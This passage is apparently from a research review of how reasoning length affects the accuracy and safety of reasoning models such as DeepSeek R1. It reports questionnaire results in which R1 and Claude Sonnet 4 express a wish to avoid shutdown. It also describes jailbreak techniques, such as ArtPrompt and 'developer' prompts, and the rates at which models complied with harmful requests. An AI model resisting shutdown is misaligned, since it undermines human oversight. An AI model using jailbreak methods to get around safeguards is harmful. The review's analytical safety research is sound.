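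Guo and colleagues' main task was a puzzle in which the model reorders a list by swapping neighbouring items. On puzzles that need more than 20 swaps, R1 solved 39.7% by reasoning alone and 93.1% when it could call a program that searches for the solution. Telling R1 the smallest number of swaps needed raised its score to 45.9%, and encouraging it to reason longer gave 40.4%. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 solutions of the ideal length raised its score by only 0.9 points. Guo and colleagues attribute these results to a limit in the architecture that training can't remove, though one small model and 5,000 examples are weak evidence for that.

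The evidence for the attention mechanism is also mostly correlational. In five open models, attention was more spread out where accuracy was lower, but both change with puzzle depth. The paper estimates that the measured spreading accounts for only about 11% of the growth in error, and it doesn't measure the suspected cause of the rest. It restricts the theory to tasks that require tracking an exact state over many steps, and explicitly excludes most problems like those in GSM8K, which need few steps. The theory therefore can't explain the steepest fall that Ghosal and colleagues reported.

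Wang and Reid argue that length doesn't matter in itself. In support, they found that the link between length and errors vanished among answers that follow the same plan. They also had a language model that didn't know which answers were right label the extra text in each longer answer. Restating or elaborating made no difference to which answer of a pair won. For the distilled R1 models, checking a result or substituting it back into the problem was more common in the longer answers that won.

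They then had models rewrite traces in concise and wordy forms with the same facts, operations and intermediate values. The wordy versions raised accuracy in 25 of 32 combinations of model and test set by at least one of two measures, typically by 1 to 4 points. The advantage grew when they replaced every number with a placeholder, but filler text of the same length gave no advantage. These results are hard to reconcile with any theory that extra tokens are harmful in themselves. They fit the idea that harm comes from the content of the tokens, such as a new mistake or an unfounded doubt. But the rewritten traces are much shorter than a trace extended to 16,000 tokens with "Wait", so length might still matter at that extreme.

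### Deep problems and long traces

The accumulated-error account and the attention account both count steps, but a problem that needs many steps does not necessarily produce a trace with many tokens. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that trace length often reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data, not how much computation it requires. Ghosal and colleagues lengthened traces by adding "Wait", which left the depth of the problems unchanged. Guo and colleagues made problems deeper by increasing the number of swaps and did not control trace length.

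In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) varied the depth of logic problems that were simple in almost every other way. Each prompt contained a series of rules of the form "if A then B, if B then C", a starting fact, and a question about whether the last item in the chain was true. The labels were random strings, and the chains had up to 128 steps. At the longest length, seven ordinary models each answered all 20 questions correctly with output limited to 128 tokens, while the distilled R1 models scored 70% (Llama 8B), 85% (Qwen 14B) and 95% (Qwen 7B).

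The right answer to all of these questions is "True", so a model that always says "True" scores 100% without following a single rule. The perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that deep problems need no long trace. The lower scores do show that the distilled models sometimes reasoned their way to a wrong answer, but with 20 questions each, the size of that effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the Llama model's 70% runs from 48% to 86%.

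The benchmark weakens the idea that the number of steps alone sets a limit. Guo and colleagues found that models fell below 50% on their puzzles at between 19 and 31 swaps, yet two of the three distilled models still followed at least 85% of the 128-step logic chains. A swapping puzzle with 16 items requires the model to carry the whole order, about 44 bits of information, from one step to the next, while a logic chain requires it to carry only the current label. The amount a model has to track probably matters more than the number of steps.

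In another part of the benchmark, Islam and colleagues added a statement that contradicted a middle link of a five-step chain and counted "Indeterminate" as the right answer. The ordinary instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B got none of 40 such questions right, while the distilled R1 model built on Llama 8B got 29 right.

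## Tasks on which a larger reasoning budget lowers accuracy

Most of the declines described so far came from existing tests, on which longer reasoning sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) instead built tasks meant to make accuracy fall as reasoning grows. Most of the team worked at or with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They released the paper in July 2025 and revised it that December.

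The tests covered nine reasoning models from 2025: R1, the open models Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, three Claude models (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4) and three OpenAI models (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3). The R1 copy was compressed to 4 bits per weight, so it may not behave exactly like the original.

### Requested and natural lengths

In one setup, the prompt included a token budget, such as 1,024 or 16,384, a keyword such as "think harder" and an instruction to use every token. For a budget of zero, the team gave R1 an empty reasoning trace, so it had to answer immediately. They couldn't switch off reasoning in OpenAI's models, so they used the built-in low, medium and high settings instead. They ran each question three times per budget, then plotted average accuracy against the average number of tokens used.

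Marjanović and colleagues had found that R1 almost ignores such requests on AIME problems. Here its traces got longer as the budget grew, perhaps because the prompt was more forceful and the questions were easier, but the increase was not proportional.

In the other setup, the prompt mentioned no budget. The team drew five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and calculated accuracy at each rank. Every rank contains each question once, which controls for differences in question difficulty. As in Marjanović and colleagues' AIME experiment, however, this does not control for attempts that go wrong early.

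The team called a trend inverse if accuracy fell by more than 2 percentage points or prediction error grew by more than 0.05, with no overlap between the 95% confidence intervals. They labelled a change of that size with overlapping intervals "noisy" and a smaller change "flat".

The fewer the questions, the larger a fall in accuracy must be to stand out from noise. The counting tasks have 1,500 answers per budget at each level of difficulty, so an accuracy near 95% is known to within about one point. There are only 200 logic puzzles, in four sizes. If the sizes are equally common, each has about 150 answers per budget, and an accuracy near 50% is known only to within eight points. A ten-point fall on one size of puzzle would therefore be indistinguishable from noise.

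### Counting two pieces of fruit

In the Misleading Math task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with a friend's riddle about a 61% probability that they are particular varieties, and must work out how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Each of the 2,500 questions contains one to five such distractors.

With little or no reasoning, every model answered nearly every question correctly. As the requested budget grew, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. One question mentions a board game and a video game, probabilities of 13% and 61%, a likely maximum of 38 games, and a friend's hint that the total is even. Without reasoning, Opus 4 gave the correct answer, 2. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it reached 2 more than once in its trace but kept returning to the percentages, and finally answered 26 because 13 × 2 is even and below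 38.

R1's accuracy fell more steeply than any other model's on this task, but only when the team let its reasoning length vary naturally. With five distractors, its shortest traces were right about 70% of the time and its longest about 30%. When the team requested particular lengths, R1 showed no clear trend. If longer reasoning had caused the 40-point drop, accuracy should also have fallen somewhat as the requested budget grew. More likely, R1 pursued the distractors on some attempts, which made those attempts both long and wrong.

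Misleading Python replaces the riddles with code. In one question, a friend runs a line of code that divides the factorial of 3 by the greatest common divisor of 8 and 12, and claims the result is related to the fruits. Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% with extended reasoning, while R1's changed little in either setup. OpenAI's models improved with larger budgets but remained less accurate than Opus 4, even after its decline.

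The third counting task uses the wording of famous paradoxes. In one question, there is a 50.7% chance that two people in a room of n share a birthday, and the model must say how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. In their reasoning traces, the models often started by noting the resemblance to the Birthday Paradox and then applied its solution. Both R1 and Opus 4 became less accurate with longer reasoning, whether or not the prompt set the length. o3 did better when the team added more distractors, presumably because they hid the resemblance.

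Gema and colleagues suggest that training has rewarded models for recognising known problems. That would fit R1, whose training rewarded correct answers to many mathematics problems, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

### Predicting a student's grade

Grades Regression uses a public survey of students' daily habits. The model predicts a student's grade (0 to 10) from their stress level and their hours of study, sleep, exercise and socialising. The score is the root mean square error, a measure of how far predictions fall from the real grades.

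One student in the set studies 6.2 hours a day, sleeps 6.4 and exercises 9, and has a grade of 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384. The reasoning in the longest trace was that so much exercise and so little sleep must outweigh the study time.

R1's error grew with the requested budget. The revised paper also reports how strongly R1's predictions correlated with each habit, on a scale from −1 to 1:

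| | Real grades | R1 without reasoning | R1 with reasoning, all budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study hours | 0.73 | 0.10 | −0.19 to −0.16 |
| Sleep hours | −0.10 | 0.62 | 0.62 to 0.67 |
| High stress | 0.53 | −0.33 | −0.58 to −0.56 |

R1 assumed that sleep raises grades and stress lowers them, which is a reasonable guess about students in general but wrong for this survey, in which stressed students did better. For R1, the harm seems to come from reasoning at all rather than from reasoning for longer, because almost all of the change occurred between no reasoning and the smallest budget.

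A single outlier can also distort R1's average error. In several cases R1 gave the student's ID number instead of a grade, and the team capped each error at 1,000. Across 1,500 answers, one error at the cap would raise the average by about 0.67, or 13 times the threshold for a trend, though it would also widen the confidence interval. At natural lengths, R1 showed no clear trend.

When the models were shown 8 or 16 other students and their grades, the decline disappeared in every model except o3-mini. The examples have to resemble the student in question, though. In a variant of the data, the team took examples from one group of students and asked about another. The error was then 1.2 to 1.5 points, and longer reasoning did not reduce it. With examples from the same group, the error was 0.2 to 0.25 points.

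### Logic grids

Zebra Puzzles describe people standing in a row, each with a different hobby, sport, favourite flower and so on. The model gets a list of clues, many of them irrelevant in the smaller puzzles, and must work out, for instance, where the supporter of a particular football team is standing. The team estimated that filling in the largest grids without backtracking takes about 6,400 tokens, which is within their limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens.

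When no reasoning budget was set, all nine models were less accurate in their longer traces, and R1's accuracy fell the most. The models worked through the clues in order in the shortest traces, but in the longest they tried one arrangement after another and kept rechecking earlier deductions.

When a reasoning length was requested, by contrast, the three Claude models and o3-mini became more accurate overall with larger budgets, and results for the other five models, including R1, were noisy. The paper's main discussion describes R1's decline here as pronounced, but the result was noisy by the paper's own criterion, and the appendix describes it as flat to noisy. The decline at natural lengths may therefore come mostly from attempts that had already gone wrong.

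### R1 beside the other open models

| Task | R1, requested length | R1, natural length | Other open models, requested length | Other open models, natural length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading Math | no clear trend | worse | both better | both worse |
| Misleading Python | flat | no clear trend | Qwen3 unclear, QwQ flat | Qwen3 unclear, QwQ flat |
| Famous paradoxes | worse | worse | Qwen3 better, QwQ worse | Qwen3 better, QwQ worse |
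| Grades, no examples | worse | no clear trend | Qwen3 better, QwQ unclear | both unclear |
| Zebra Puzzles | no clear trend | worse | both unclear | both worse |

Only two of R1's declines, on the paradox questions and the grades, appeared when the team set the reasoning length. R1's results are therefore weaker evidence for the paper's claim than those of the Claude models, whose accuracy fell on both Misleading Math and Misleading Python as the requested budget grew. OpenAI's models were the most resistant to distractors, although o3-mini had the most persistent decline on grades.

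Results also differed among the three open models. Qwen3-32B improved with a larger reasoning budget on three tasks where R1 either got worse or showed no trend, so one open reasoning model's results do not reliably predict another's.

### Answers about being switched off

The team also tested models on 15 sets of human-written multiple-choice questions from Perez and colleagues' 2023 study of risks from advanced AI. Among other things, the questions cover whether a model would accept changes to its goals, cooperate with other AI systems, seek power or wealth, or object to being shut down. The score is the share of answers that match the behaviour a developer would want.

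R1 showed no trend on any of the 15 tasks, and most results for the other models were also flat or noisy. Several models gave fewer desirable answers to questions about accepting changes to their goals once they reasoned at all, but the effect mostly levelled off with further reasoning. o3-mini got worse with more reasoning on questions about preferring short-term to long-term rewards.

The clearest change came on 953 questions about self-preservation. In one, the user has developed a better assistant and plans to unplug the model, which must choose whether it is okay with that. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted shutdown in 60% of its answers without extended reasoning and 47% with the most reasoning. o3 rose from 72% to 76%. R1 stayed at 71% to 72% at every reasoning length, so more than a quarter of its answers expressed a wish to continue.

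Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference for continued operation. With a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, it wrote about continued operation mainly in terms of usefulness. With 16,384 tokens, its language became more emotional and introspective, and it described a reluctance to lose the ability to help people. Its responses at this budget also often included doubts about whether the preference was real or simulated.

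A fall of 13 points over 953 questions is unlikely to be due to chance, although the team singled out this set because its trend was clear. The result shows that reasoning length can change a model's answers about itself, so a safety test run only with short reasoning may miss answers that users would see at longer settings. It gives little information about what the model would do if someone tried to shut it down, because choosing option B in a questionnaire has no consequences. There is also no good reason to treat the long answer as the model's true view and the short one as a cover, since the short answer could come from a trained habit of denial and the long one from a trained habit of writing reflective prose.

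Reasoning length didn't affect R1's answers to these questions, but this result likewise doesn't show how R1 would behave in other situations or handle harmful requests.

### Tests on which accuracy held steady

Accuracy hardly changed with reasoning length when the team ran the requested-length setup on three sets of school arithmetic problems and a fourth set with irrelevant facts added. However, the traces stayed under 1,000 tokens, shorter than on Misleading Math, so the result is compatible with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that small distilled models lose accuracy on the same kind of problem when "Wait" extends their traces to 16,000 tokens.

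The team also tried nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones (McKenzie et al., 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). One task redefines π as 462 and tests whether the model uses the new value. Another asks for an unusual ending to a well-known phrase. Longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference. The main exception was Sonnet 4, which did worse on the phrase task once reasoning was switched on, though its accuracy didn't fall further as its traces grew. So larger models probably go wrong on these tasks for a different reason than reasoning models do on the fruit questions.

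The kind of distractor also mattered. Accuracy fell by at most about two points when the distractors were remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment instead of probabilities and code. The models seem to go wrong when the irrelevant material looks like something to calculate with.

These controls show that the decline depends on the task, but they can't show on which tasks R1's accuracy would hold, because they used only Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3.

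### Tasks designed to mislead

The most obvious criticism is that Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke the failure. Few users will ask questions like the one about how many fruits they have, which follows a riddle about Navel oranges. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tasks are synthetic, but argue that this isolates the flaw and may understate the problem in more complex settings.

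The revised paper adds 200 counting questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with fluent, plausible distractors instead of ones inserted from templates. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 were still less accurate with larger reasoning budgets, so stilted wording can't explain the whole effect. But Sonnet 4.5 was instructed to write distractors that would sway the reader from the right answer, so the results don't show how often ordinary prompts cause the problem.

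A similar change to the grades task added a sentence about research on what predicts academic success. Some versions named study hours and others referred vaguely to "time investment". Study hours are the best predictor, but the models relied on them too heavily, and all the models tested except Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B still got worse with more reasoning. Giving the models real examples of other students worked better than giving them general advice.

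The wording of the prompt is a more serious worry, because telling a model to use every token might push it to invent complications. The team therefore ran a third setup with the Claude and OpenAI models, in which they gave each model a budget but told it that it did not have to use all of it. They conclude from the three setups that their findings are robust to changes in the prompt.

The Claude models' accuracy on Misleading Math fell in all three setups, but in other cases the prompt can evidently change the direction of a trend as well as its size. On Zebra Puzzles, o3-mini and o4-mini tended to improve when told to use the whole budget, but got worse when the budget was optional or absent. Opus 4 lost less accuracy on Misleading Python and on grades when the budget was optional. R1's largest decline appeared only in the setup with no budget.

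A reader of *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, the team's summary on the forum LessWrong, raised a different objection, that confusion could cause both long reasoning and wrong answers. This is a good objection to the natural-length results, including R1's fall from 70% to 30%. It is much weaker against the requested-length results, because each point there averages all the answers at one budget, whether or not the model was confused. The decline of the Claude models on the counting tasks is therefore the paper's best evidence that asking for more reasoning can itself lower accuracy.

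### Whether the failures persist

Later studies mostly use different tasks, so they test the general effect rather than these particular failures. Zhou, Ling and colleagues report in *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) that each additional reasoning token helps much less at large budgets, and that extended reasoning is associated with abandoning previously correct answers. The LessWrong reader's objection also applies to that association.

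*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) finds what it calls "negative" scaling on questions that depend mainly on factual knowledge. This matters for the criticism above because people often ask such questions, and the effect doesn't require an added distractor. But the failure is different, since more reasoning can't easily supply a fact the model never learned.

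Results are also difficult to compare across studies. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a "budget" can refer to extending one trace, sampling many complete answers or searching over partial ones, which use computation differently and fail in different ways. Gema and colleagues only varied the length of single traces, so their results don't apply to systems that use a larger budget for several independent attempts. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* extends the term "inverse scaling" to models that become less robust with more reasoning when attackers can access the trace.

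Some evidence suggests that training can remove the decline in accuracy with longer reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that reason about sound. As reasoning grew longer, accuracy collapsed in an untrained model and fluctuated without clear benefit in one trained by standard reinforcement learning. After training that also rewarded the quality of the reasoning process, accuracy rose steadily with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with traces of 35 to 40 tokens. R1's traces on a competition problem are hundreds of times longer, so it is uncertain whether the same training would work for a model like R1.

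## R1's answers to harmful requests when its reasoning is skipped, shortened or extended

A longer reasoning trace gives a model more room to recognize that a request is harmful, but also to work out how to fulfill it. The trace can contain dangerous material even when the final answer is a refusal.

### R1's safety scores with and without the trace

DeepSeek's safety report, a supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model built from the same base. The two differ most on HarmBench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. DeepSeek used GPT-4o to judge the responses and scored R1 twice, once on its full output and once with the reasoning trace hidden.

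It also reports each score with and without an external filter that runs on DeepSeek's service. The filter checks each user message for risky keywords, uses V3 to review flagged conversations against a list of safety rules, and retracts responses that break them. Anyone who downloads R1's weights gets the model without this filter.

| HarmBench safety score | Model alone | With the external filter |
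|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.0% | 96.0% |
| R1, trace hidden | 58.0% | 96.3% |
| R1, trace included | 35.0% | 89.3% |

Without the filter, R1 scores 32 points below V3 when the reasoning trace is judged along with the final answer, and 9 points below when only the answer is judged. Most of the 32-point gap therefore comes from responses in which GPT-4o rated the trace unsafe but the answer safe. The filtered scores are a poor measure of R1's own safety, because DeepSeek counted every refusal by the filter as a safe response.

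DeepSeek blames R1's low score partly on copyright, since R1 writes out song lyrics when asked. On five other public safety tests, R1 scored between 94.8% and 97.5%. But copyright can't explain the whole gap. Marjanović and colleagues gave R1 and V3 200 HarmBench requests from six categories that did not include copyright. Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 60 of R1's responses as harmful (30.0%) and 36 of V3's (18.0%). Half of the 24 extra harmful responses came from the 28 requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where R1 gave 13 and V3 gave one. On the other 172 requests the rates were much closer, with 47 harmful responses from R1 and 35 from V3.

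DeepSeek's in-house test of 1,120 questions in Chinese and English shows a similar difference. Without the filter, 25.2% of R1's responses were unsafe, compared with 17.6% of V3's. The report's claim that R1 handles questions about illegal behaviour exceptionally well holds only with the filter, which cut the unsafe share in that category from 28.9% to 6.6%. When DeepSeek added jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, R1's overall unsafe share rose to 85.9% and V3's to 36.4%.

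R1 no longer did worse than V3 in the next releases. On 120 harmful prompts in the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), the May 2025 version of R1 gave harmful responses to 30.0% and the March 2025 version of V3 to 30.8%. On jailbreak prompts, the rates were 39.6% for R1 and 66.7% for V3.

### Three ways of changing the trace

*SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, February 2025) tested 12 reasoning models, including R1 and its six distilled models. The prompts were the 310 requests in StrongReject, which break common usage policies, and 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, a set modelled on tactics that real users have tried.

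To choose a judge, they labelled 272 responses by hand and compared four automatic methods against those labels. Llama-Guard matched 88.2% of the labels, and the next best method matched 80.9%. They then used Llama-Guard to measure the share of each model's responses that were safe when the model always chose its most likely next token. R1 scored 84.7% on StrongReject and 62.8% on WildJailbreak. The distilled models scored between 19.2% and 55.3% on StrongReject, so their results are a poor guide to how safe R1 is.

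Testing only one answer per prompt also understates the risk, because a user can ask again. The team had the 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen answer each of 60 StrongReject prompts five times. Overall, 58.7% of the answers were safe, but all five were safe for only 31.7% of the prompts.

Jiang and colleagues also judged the R1 models' traces and answers separately. On StrongReject, 22.4% of responses paired an unsafe trace with a safe answer, and 1.7% paired a safe trace with an unsafe answer. The figures on WildJailbreak were 8.1% and 6.5%. An unsafe trace was followed by a safe answer 39% of the time on StrongReject and 18% of the time on WildJailbreak. These shares are rough, because safety classifiers are less reliable on traces than on answers. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a drop of up to 20 points in a standard accuracy measure, which they attribute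 to traces mixing safe and unsafe passages and mentioning harmful topics innocently.

The team then changed the length of the traces in the six distilled models. They did not run this part on R1.

- **ZeroThink** opens the response with an empty trace, so the model has to answer immediately.
- **LessThink** fills the trace with one ready-made sentence, in which the model remarks that it can answer without much thought.
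- **MoreThink** is the lengthening half of budget forcing, applied until the model has tried to close its trace ten times or the trace reaches 10,000 tokens.

The table gives the share of safe responses on StrongReject, followed by the share on WildJailbreak.

| Distilled model | Default | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 19.2% / 48.8% | 95.2% / 92.8% | 71.2% / 68.4% | 31.0% / 61.2% |
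| Qwen 7B | 36.4% / 49.6% | 99.7% / 89.2% | 94.2% / 64.0% | 42.2% / 52.0% |
| Llama 8B | 46.6% / 48.8% | 99.7% / 96.8% | 98.1% / 70.8% | 61.3% / 52.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 42.8% / 54.8% | 99.7% / 97.6% | 99.4% / 81.2% | 73.2% / 57.6% |
| Qwen 32B | 50.5% / 57.2% | 99.7% / 98.8% | 99.7% / 92.4% | 76.4% / 58.8% |
| Llama 70B | 55.3% / 67.2% | 99.7% / 98.8% | 99.7% / 94.8% | 86.9% / 73.6% |

Every model was safer under all three settings than under the default, on both sets. This is puzzling if safety depends on reasoning length, since the models were safer with both less and more reasoning. The gains from MoreThink vary much more than those from ZeroThink, though. They reach 31.6 points on StrongReject, but on WildJailbreak four of the six models gained only 1.6 to 3.2 points, or four to eight prompts out of 250.

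### Why skipping the trace helps

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models have a strong "instinct" for safety. Without a reasoning trace, a model can't write unsafe reasoning that leads to an unsafe answer, so it falls back on this instinct.

Part of the gain may come from the scoring. The team says it scored the trace and the answer together, and a response without a trace gives the judge less text to flag. If only the final answers had counted, about 63.5% of the default StrongReject responses would have been safe (the 41.1% with a safe trace and answer plus the 22.4% with only a safe answer). ZeroThink scored at least 95%, so the scoring can't explain the whole gain.

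The team didn't try the three settings on harmless requests, which is the larger gap in the evidence. Llama-Guard counts any harmless text as safe, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. ZeroThink's results could come from R1 distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or from a tendency to refuse whenever the trace is empty.

It is also unclear where the instinct would come from. DeepSeek built the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama from a base model, not from the version that Meta trained to refuse harmful requests. Its near-perfect score with an empty trace therefore probably comes more from the examples DeepSeek generated with R1 than from older safety training. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 often writes no trace when it answers questions in Chinese. If some of DeepSeek's training examples combined an empty trace with a refusal, the distilled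 models may have learned to associate the two. This is a guess, but testing the models on harmless requests with an empty trace would help to settle it, because a model that had learned this association would refuse some of those too.

The basic result holds up in a later study, *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three of the distilled models on WildJailbreak with reasoning on and off, and found them unsafe only when reasoning was on.

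The effect is much smaller in models trained to work both with and without reasoning. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) gave three Qwen3 models 2,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts. Turning reasoning on raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14-billion one and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32-billion one. *Beyond SFT* (2025) also found Qwen3-8B less safe with reasoning on. In *SafeRBench* (2025), reasoning made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier but mid-sized ones safer. In the *FlagEval* tests, DeepSeek's V3.1, which also has both modes, gave harmful responses slightly less often with reasoning (26.7%) than without (28.3%). On jailbreak prompts, the rates were 25.0% with reasoning and 34.4% without.

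Reasoning therefore doesn't have a fixed effect on safety. The distilled R1 models are an extreme case, perhaps because they learned to reason only by imitating R1. By contrast, DeepSeek also rewarded R1 itself for harmless traces and answers during the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round of reinforcement learning.

### Why extending the trace might also help

For MoreThink, Jiang and colleagues suggest that a long context lets the model look back over its reasoning and catch the parts that would lead to an unsafe response. Their setup gives this some support. The models always chose the most likely token, so a MoreThink trace should match the default trace until the model first tries to stop. The gain on StrongReject must then come from what the model wrote after that point, or from how the judge read the longer text. Wu found that the 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen almost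 never changed its answer to mathematics problems after "Wait". But with MoreThink, the same model's share of safe responses rose by 26 points, so its decisions about harmful requests seem much easier to overturn.

This doesn't show that length itself was the cause. "Wait" suggests that something is wrong with the preceding text, which is a useful hint after a plan to help with a crime. The experiment didn't test extensions with a neutral phrase, which would separate the effect of the hint from that of length. The judge may also overlook a harmful passage more easily among thousands of tokens of other text. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found in a pilot test that s1-32B refused less often when prompted for longer reasoning.

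The content of R1's reasoning trace explains its answers to harmful requests better than the trace's length does. An empty or one-sentence trace leaves no room to plan a harmful answer, and repeated doubts in an extended trace give the model several chances to drop a plan it has made. The default trace is long enough for planning and lacks those interruptions. Researchers disagree on how much the trace influences the answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) finds that a model's choice to refuse or comply is already largely detectable when the trace begins, while *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) finds that holding a trace fixed makes the outcome much more predictable.

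### A cap on R1's total output

Only one of these experiments varied length in R1 itself. In *Output Length Effect on DeepSeek-R1's Safety in Forced Thinking*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) at HydroX AI, an AI safety company, forced R1 to begin with a reasoning trace and limited its total output to 256, 512 or 8,000 tokens. The prompts came from a set of more than 100,000 that covers many kinds of jailbreak, and the company's own model scored each response from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest).

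Shorter responses were less safe overall, but the effect varied by attack. Longer outputs were safer against ArtPrompt, which hides words in pictures made of text characters, and against "developer"-type prompts. But safety scores fell for requests in code or in several languages once outputs passed 512 tokens.

A cap on output is a poor measure of reasoning length because it covers the trace and the answer together. A limit of 256 or 512 tokens, well below R1's average even on grade-school arithmetic, will often cut R1 off before it finishes reasoning. The judge then scores an unfinished trace, in which R1 may not yet have refused. ZeroThink's responses are also short, but they are complete, so its results don't conflict with these. A higher cap allows R1 to finish but doesn't make it reason for longer. Li and colleagues themselves found that the trace made up a smaller share of the output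 as the output grew.

The scores are also hard to check. Li and colleagues present them as charts and correlations without a table of values, and don't compare the company's model with human judges, although they acknowledge that it may miss nuances. They go on to argue that R1's reinforcement learning must be what makes longer outputs safer, using the formula

$$S(L) = \alpha L + \beta\theta + \gamma\pi^* + \epsilon$$

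where S is the safety score, L the output length, θ the share of the output that is reasoning, π\* the model's trained policy and ε an error term. Safety rose with length while θ fell, they reason, so the policy term must have made up the difference. But a positive α could do that alone, as longer outputs would then be safer whatever the policy did. They never estimate the coefficients, so the formula doesn't support the conclusion.

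### Safety training with long, short and template reasoning

Skipping the trace also gives up the reasoning that makes these models useful, so researchers have tried to train them to reason safely. Jiang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter distilled model answer each prompt five times and kept only prompts for which all five answers were safe, which produced 40,000 training examples. Training on these raised the 7-billion-parameter distilled model's share of safe responses on StrongReject from 36.4% to 53.4% and left its score on a coding test almost unchanged, at 39.6% compared with 39.3% before. Training on GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts, which contain no reasoning trace, raised the share of safe responses to 95.2% but cut the coding score to 14.5%.

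Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, tested what kind of reasoning safety training examples should contain. They fine-tuned three distilled R1 models and a Qwen3 model on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests and 100 responses to harmless ones, changing only the form of the safe responses. R1 wrote the long examples, either with its normal prompt or with one that told it to refuse harmful requests at once and not look for other ways to comply. GPT-4o wrote the short examples, as well as template examples that check a request against eight categories of harm. The last set paired an empty reasoning trace with a fixed refusal.

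They then asked each model 50 harmful questions, both directly and in two kinds of jailbreak, and measured over-refusal on 150 harmless questions that look suspicious. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, followed by the over-refusal rate.

| Training examples | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 63.3% / 0.8% | 60.0% / 2.6% | 52.0% / 2.0% |
| Long, normal prompt | 38.0% / 2.7% | 36.0% / 1.3% | 31.3% / 0.7% |
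| Long, firm prompt | 6.7% / 6.7% | 6.0% / 5.3% | 3.3% / 7.3% |
| Short | 7.3% / 12.0% | 6.0% / 6.7% | 1.3% / 2.7% |
| Template | 4.0% / 10.7% | 7.3% / 6.0% | 2.7% / 6.0% |
| Empty trace | 63.3% / 10.0% | 34.7% / 2.0% | 26.7% / 3.3% |

Short and template reasoning worked about as well as long reasoning with the firm prompt. The small differences between them mean little, because each result is based on 150 attacks and the training examples came from different models. The choice of source model mattered more than the length of the reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen on short examples, attack success was 7.3% with examples from GPT-4o and 14.7% with examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With long examples and the firm prompt, it was 6.7% when the examples came from R1 and 14.7% when they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

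The two long sets have very different effects, and Zhang and colleagues attributed much of the difference to what they call "weak vacillation". R1 rejects the harmful request but wavers over something related, such as whether to play the character that a jailbreak prompt asks for. An automatic safety filter doesn't catch this, because nothing in the trace is dangerous. After filtering, the share of examples with weak vacillation rose from 33% to 66%. Removing every other risky pattern from the training examples brought no improvement, but removing weak vacillation as well cut attack success from 45% to 21%.

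Training on empty reasoning traces left the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as easy to attack as before, even though ZeroThink made the same model almost perfectly safe on StrongReject. ZeroThink forces the trace to stay empty, while a trained model can still start reasoning on a new prompt, which can lead it to comply. In the 32-billion-parameter model, this training also cut accuracy on MATH500 from 92.2% to 52.2%.

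Without the 100 example responses to harmless requests, attack success fell to between 1.3% and 2.0%, but the models refused up to 54.7% of harmless questions. This is a good reason to distrust any safety score reported without an over-refusal rate, including ZeroThink's near-perfect ones.

Chen and colleagues tried to keep the safety benefit of an empty trace without removing the reasoning. They trained a small classifier to predict whether a safe model, such as a reasoning model with its trace switched off, would refuse a given request. Then they fine-tuned the reasoning models so that their internal representation of a request, before the trace begins, matched the classifier's prediction. The models also learned to refuse harmful requests directly and to reason as usual about harmless ones. On StrongReject, the attack success rate of the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen fell from 66.0%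 to 5.4%. Training on Jiang and colleagues' examples lowered it to 45.2%. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning ability stayed close to the original.

### Where harm enters a trace

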